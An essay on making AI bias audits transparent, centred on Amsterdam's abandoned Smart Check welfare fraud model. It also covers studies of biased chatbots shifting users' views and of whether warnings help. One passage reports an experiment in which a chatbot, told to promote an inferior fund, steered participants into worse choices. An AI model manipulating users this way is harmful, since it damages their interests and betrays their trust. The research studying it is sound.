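A company can publish the rules it wants a model to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. If a chatbot gives its own opinion on abortion, a reader can check whether the rules allow that, which helps distinguish a malfunction from company policy. Published rules don't show how often the model follows them, though, and someone still has to interpret a rule to be objective.

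Open tests give evidence of how a model behaves. Anthropic published its rubric for even-handedness, so Amayuelas and colleagues could reuse it and discover how much the pass rate depended on the grader. But a company can also train its model on published questions. The secret benchmarks in the American government's draft contract terms avoid that problem, but outsiders can't check them for slant. An auditor could get some of both benefits by publishing each year's questions after the test and writing new ones for the next.

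Few chatbot users will read a rubric, but the food-style label that Fisher and colleagues propose would give them a short summary of a model's political leanings. Unlike laboratory tests for sugar, tests of political lean measure different things, as the conflicting studies of reward models showed. A label would therefore have to name the test behind each figure.

A chatbot could also check each of its answers for bias and label it, but Fisher and colleagues warn that this self-analysis might amplify the bias. They suggest outside tools instead, although in 2025 they knew of none designed to detect political bias.

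An audit trail is a dated record of what developers decided, who decided it and which alternatives they rejected. It can show whether a developer tried several fairness measures and reported only the one that the model passed. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, a philosophical paper, calls extensive documentation crucial and suggests questions it should answer, including what the model is for and when anyone can say that it has achieved that purpose. However, developers write the trail themselves and can omit meetings that would embarrass them.

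Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, keeps a public record of its rulings on ethical questions in particular systems. It has concluded that governments should use algorithms to profile welfare recipients only under strictly defined conditions, and without protected characteristics such as gender, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). A city with a similar system can adopt that reasoning or explain why its case is different. But the rulings are not binding, and leaving out a characteristic may achieve little, as with nationality in DWP's model.

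### A sample disclosure

A disclosure for a bias audit can fit on one page. The example below uses invented department details and the invented fraud model that scored 1,000 claimants in each of two groups.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim of the model | Find requests with a high risk of fraud |
| Norm | Flags should be correct equally often in both groups, to within five percentage points |
| Result | Pass: 60% of flags are correct in group A and 60% in group B |
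| Result under a norm we rejected | Fail: we flag 40% of honest claimants in group A and 17% in group B |
| Error costs | We flag requests with more than a 20% chance of fraud, which treats a missed fraud as four times as bad as a false alarm |
| Test cases | Requests from April to September, one per claimant. We count a flag as correct if staff refused the request. We did not test race, because too few claimants had stated it |
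| Who chose | The head of fraud prevention chose the threshold and the norm, and overruled the claimants' panel, which wanted equal false-alarm rates |
| How to check | We publish our code and the counts for each group, and will run other people's tests on request |

An institution is most likely to leave out the result under the rejected norm, because that result shows a failure. The entry on error costs puts a technical setting in terms a claimant can dispute. Hardly anyone has a view on whether a threshold should be 20%, but many people will have one on whether missing a fraud is four times as bad as delaying an honest person's money. The disclosure also names an office, so the claimants' panel knows whom to challenge.

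### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

Amsterdam came closer to this kind of openness than most governments. In 2019 its welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out benefit applications for investigation. Investigators can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and in more than half of cases they find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find wrongdoing in a higher share of them. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and the government resigned.

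The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender or nationality. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Staff chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score.

The city also had to choose a fairness norm. It aimed for an equal "false positive share", meaning that the model should wrongly flag the same percentage of all applicants in each group, because it considered needless investigations harmful and wanted to spread that harm evenly. It rejected the norm that a flag should be equally likely to be correct in each group, arguing that this concerned the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

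Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that show how much this mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's norm) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
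| Share flagged among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and against Dutch applicants on the other. Meeting the city's norm would not have closed the gap in the last row either. If $p$ is the share of a group whose applications do need investigation, then

$$\text{false positive share} = (1-p) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

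The table implies that $p$ was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7% with $p$ unchanged in both groups, the non-Dutch false-alarm rate would have been 13.7/40.3, or 34%, well above the 25.9% for Dutch applicants. A blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have been more likely to face an investigation than a blameless Dutch one, even though the city chose its norm to protect blameless applicants.

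#### What the city corrected

In 2021 and 2022 the city consulted the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. Its members objected to the use of age, and the developers removed age and other variables that might discriminate. But the council wanted the project to end. It pointed out that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and thought scoring everyone to find them was disproportionate, but the city went ahead with the project.

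Tests in 2022 showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. They did the opposite for applications that had not needed investigation. This made the model less likely to associate the circumstances of non-Western applicants with a need for investigation, and the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared.

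Reweighting reduced the gap between one pair of groups on the measure the city had chosen, but other gaps grew. Flags became less equally reliable for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the model, which already treated full-time parents worse than other people, put them at an even greater disadvantage.

#### What the pilot showed

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find something.

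The model flagged too many people partly because investigators had confirmed a problem in more than half of its training cases, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. As a result, its threshold was too low for the cases it scored in practice. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the journalists could not find an equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

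The city's own account is more favorable. According to its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model had fully replaced the old procedure during the pilot, so the city had no current results from caseworkers to compare it with. That makes any claim of better performance hard to assess.

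Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The project team had wanted about another year to improve it. City councillors backed his decision the following April. The work had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, which had approved the project.

#### What openness achieved

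The city's openness let outsiders find a problem that its own audit had missed. When journalists requested its code and documents in 2023, the city handed them over immediately. European privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement was the first of its kind. The journalists found the gap for parents through these tests. The city said afterwards that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

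This method requires some trust, because the city could have returned false totals. The journalists saw no sign that it had, but staff could not reproduce their original split of the records into training and test cases. A better audit trail would have prevented this problem.

The public notice was much less informative. The city's entry in the government-run Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended. It marks the model as out of use but still lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the old procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff. It includes no results from the pilot. Anyone who relied on the register would think Amsterdam had abandoned a fair and effective system.

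### Do warnings protect people?

Journalists can run tests, but most people who learn about a bias can only keep it in mind. Many won't even notice the warning. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which a short nutrition text was labelled as written by AI. The label made little difference to how people rated the text, and only about 42% of those who read the labelled version recalled that it had mentioned a source at all.

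People who notice a bias may still be swayed by it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed a city budget with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and 5.5 points towards veterans. About 54% of those given a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and the researchers found no sign that it influenced them less than those who didn't recognise it. This is weak evidence about disclosure, because nobody had told the participants about the bias and the comparison involved few people.

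Experiments that gave people an actual warning are more informative. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* summarises two of them, with 2,582 participants. Some wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences, and their opinions moved in the direction of that bias. The researchers also tried warning people before or after they wrote, but one of them, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American that "nothing helped."

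Disclosing a financial interest did no better in an experiment reported in Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). The 3,700 participants chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of participants who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling them that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

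One experiment did find that warning people about a chatbot's political bias reduced its influence, but this made the chatbot less effective at correcting mistaken views. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds. Without a warning, their agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and had seen a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less.

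The warned participants wrote more and argued harder, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. But the chatbot was defending the expert consensus, and the warning left more of them with the wrong answer. A political label could have the same effect. Republicans who saw a model labeled as left-leaning might resist its facts as well as its slanted opinions.

#### When disclosure makes advice worse

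Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make an adviser's advice more biased, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. An adviser who has given fair warning may feel morally entitled to exaggerate, or may exaggerate to make up for the discount the client will apply. The paper also found that people don't discount advice from a biased adviser as much as they should, even when they know about the conflict.

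Suppose an adviser who earns a commission would normally recommend a price £200 too high, and the buyer would pay it. If the adviser discloses the commission and then recommends a price £400 too high, a buyer who knocks off £100 for safety still overpays by £300, which is £100 more than without the disclosure. An auditor who discloses being paid by the company under audit might similarly feel free to be more lenient.

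Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of those results would not carry over to real life, because the experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. They acknowledge that real-world conditions such as feedback and sanctions reduced the harm from disclosure in other experiments.

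Most of these participants had one conversation or one adviser and no way to check what they heard. The journalists in Amsterdam had code, documents and months to work, and they found something. This suggests that companies should publish their tests for rivals, researchers and reporters, and not rely on an on-screen notice to protect users. Institutions should remove conflicts of interest when they can, instead of disclosing them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah's *The Limits of Transparency* notes that regulators have separated auditing from consulting at accounting firms, and Gujarat's experiment stopped factories from paying their auditors directly.

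### Do audits launder political choices?

Some critics think that bias audits make matters worse by presenting political choices as technical findings. An official decides whom to investigate and which errors to tolerate, a statistician turns those decisions into a test, and the department announces that its model has passed. The public hears a technical result and doesn't realise that it depends on choices people could vote on.

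Something like this happened in Amsterdam, where Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said of the reweighted model, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." "Fair" here meant mainly that Western and non-Western applicants had about the same share of wrongful flags. It didn't cover parents or address whether the city should score applicants at all. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, worried that the many safety procedures had obscured questions such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified. She said those are matters of politics or ethics, and "something you cannot put into a checkbox". Hilde Weerts makes a related argument in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, that institutions should address the causes of discrimination and not just apply some optimisation afterwards.

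Defenders of audits can reply that the choices would exist without any test and would be harder to see. Amsterdam would not have learned that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often if it had not measured them for comparison with its model, Smart Check. When the city dropped the model, it went back to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this was also a decision, in favour of a process with its own biases. The city has promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. The audit also helped the project's critics, since the alderman said he could not have justified continuing with a model that showed enormous bias.

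The reply answers anyone who wants to abolish the tests, but not the Participation Council, whose main objection was that the city should not examine everyone's data to find fraud in 3% of applications. That objection would have applied even to a model with no disparities. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city and opposed the project, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. A bias audit of Smart Check could not have compared it with that alternative, because auditors take the system's aim as given. A department that presents a passed audit as an answer to such objections is disguising its value choice as a technical finding, even if every figure in the audit is correct.

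### Who should choose?

Publishing a choice doesn't show that the right people made it. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* surveys ways of distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate values in machine learning. Some writers approve or reject particular values, for example by requiring fairness, but people disagree about which values are legitimate. Many engineers accept any value that doesn't reduce performance, but this test misses harms that the performance metric doesn't capture.

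Philosophers of science have suggested other tests, which, according to the paper, researchers have hardly explored in machine learning. Heather Douglas's test concerns the role a value plays, which may be to help decide how much evidence is enough but not to replace the evidence. An official could therefore raise a fraud model's threshold because delays hurt poor claimants, but could not lower one group's scores to avoid bad headlines. This resembles the distinction between completing an aim and overriding it. Other philosophers ask whether a choice meets the standards people expect, or whether the whole institution is set up well enough to make such choices.

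The paper proposes that any of these tests must lead to systems that suit their context. A model must be accurate, but it must also fit its purpose, its users, the method and the background conditions, and sometimes people should reject the purpose itself. If a model works well in one hospital but patients in another misunderstand or fear it, this requirement would rule it out. But someone has to define the purpose and decide whether it is acceptable, and the candidates for that job have different strengths.

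#### Developers and users

Developers know which options are technically possible and what each one costs. But they are poorly placed to decide how much harm other people should bear, and their companies have a commercial interest in that decision. The case for letting developers choose is strongest for products that people can easily stop using.

Users could make value choices themselves, for instance by picking how a chatbot handles political questions. This respects their freedom, although people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views. The approach works badly when the person at risk is not the user. When a welfare department uses a fraud model, for example, claimants cannot adjust its settings.

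#### Affected communities

*Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people without technical training could judge public-sector systems. Its 110 participants each evaluated descriptions of up to three systems from a set of 13 that included housing allocation and immigration fraud detection. They rated how risky a mistake would be and named the groups it might harm.

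Their answers weren't arbitrary. They rated the risk of immigration fraud detection at 4.33 out of 5 and that of a system for managing renewable energy at 3.20. In 81.5% of responses they named at least one group the researchers had identified as vulnerable, though on average they found only about half of the expected groups. They named parents in just 29% of the cases where the researchers expected them to, so a panel like this might well have missed the problem that Amsterdam's analysts missed.

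The principles participants endorsed depended partly on how the question was asked. Ninety per cent agreed that AI should take people's needs into account, but almost half also agreed that algorithms should stick to their main goals and leave such needs aside. A city that wanted the public to choose a fairness norm could get different answers by changing the wording.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that good auditors expose conflicts between values as well as detecting errors. That seems right, but the study is only modest evidence that communities can audit this way. The participants were paid online workers, not residents subject to these systems, and they read descriptions without testing anything. They had also seen a worked example by a fictional social worker, which may have steered them towards concerns about equality. The researchers wrote the list of vulnerable groups, so they counted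 a participant who disagreed with it as having missed something.

People who live with a system know things that online volunteers don't. Amsterdam's Participation Council recognised the risk of discrimination before the pilot showed it, and its advice improved the model. But the council represented benefit recipients, and other residents also have a legitimate interest in how the city spends public money. The council had a right to be heard but could not stop the project, and the city has since discontinued it.

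#### Several systems at once

Nobody has to choose one set of values for all chatbot users. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda, considers replacing the single voice of today's chatbots with several distinct personas. It cites evidence that people resist opposing opinions less when they come from a chatbot than from a person, because they see chatbots as less biased. It also cites preliminary evidence that such conversations can reduce hostility towards the other side, but acknowledges that researchers have barely studied how different personas would affect bias and manipulation. Someone would still have to decide which personas to offer and which one appears first.

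A welfare department can't offer such a choice, because claimants would pick the most lenient fraud model. When people can't opt out, an elected body has the best claim to decide, since it has to weigh everyone's interests and voters can replace it. That claim is weak if officials make the decision first and inform the elected body later. Amsterdam's councillors heard about Smart Check in March 2023, after years of work and in the month the pilot was due to begin. They could have voted much earlier on the norm, the threshold and the Participation Council's objection without needing to understand the code.
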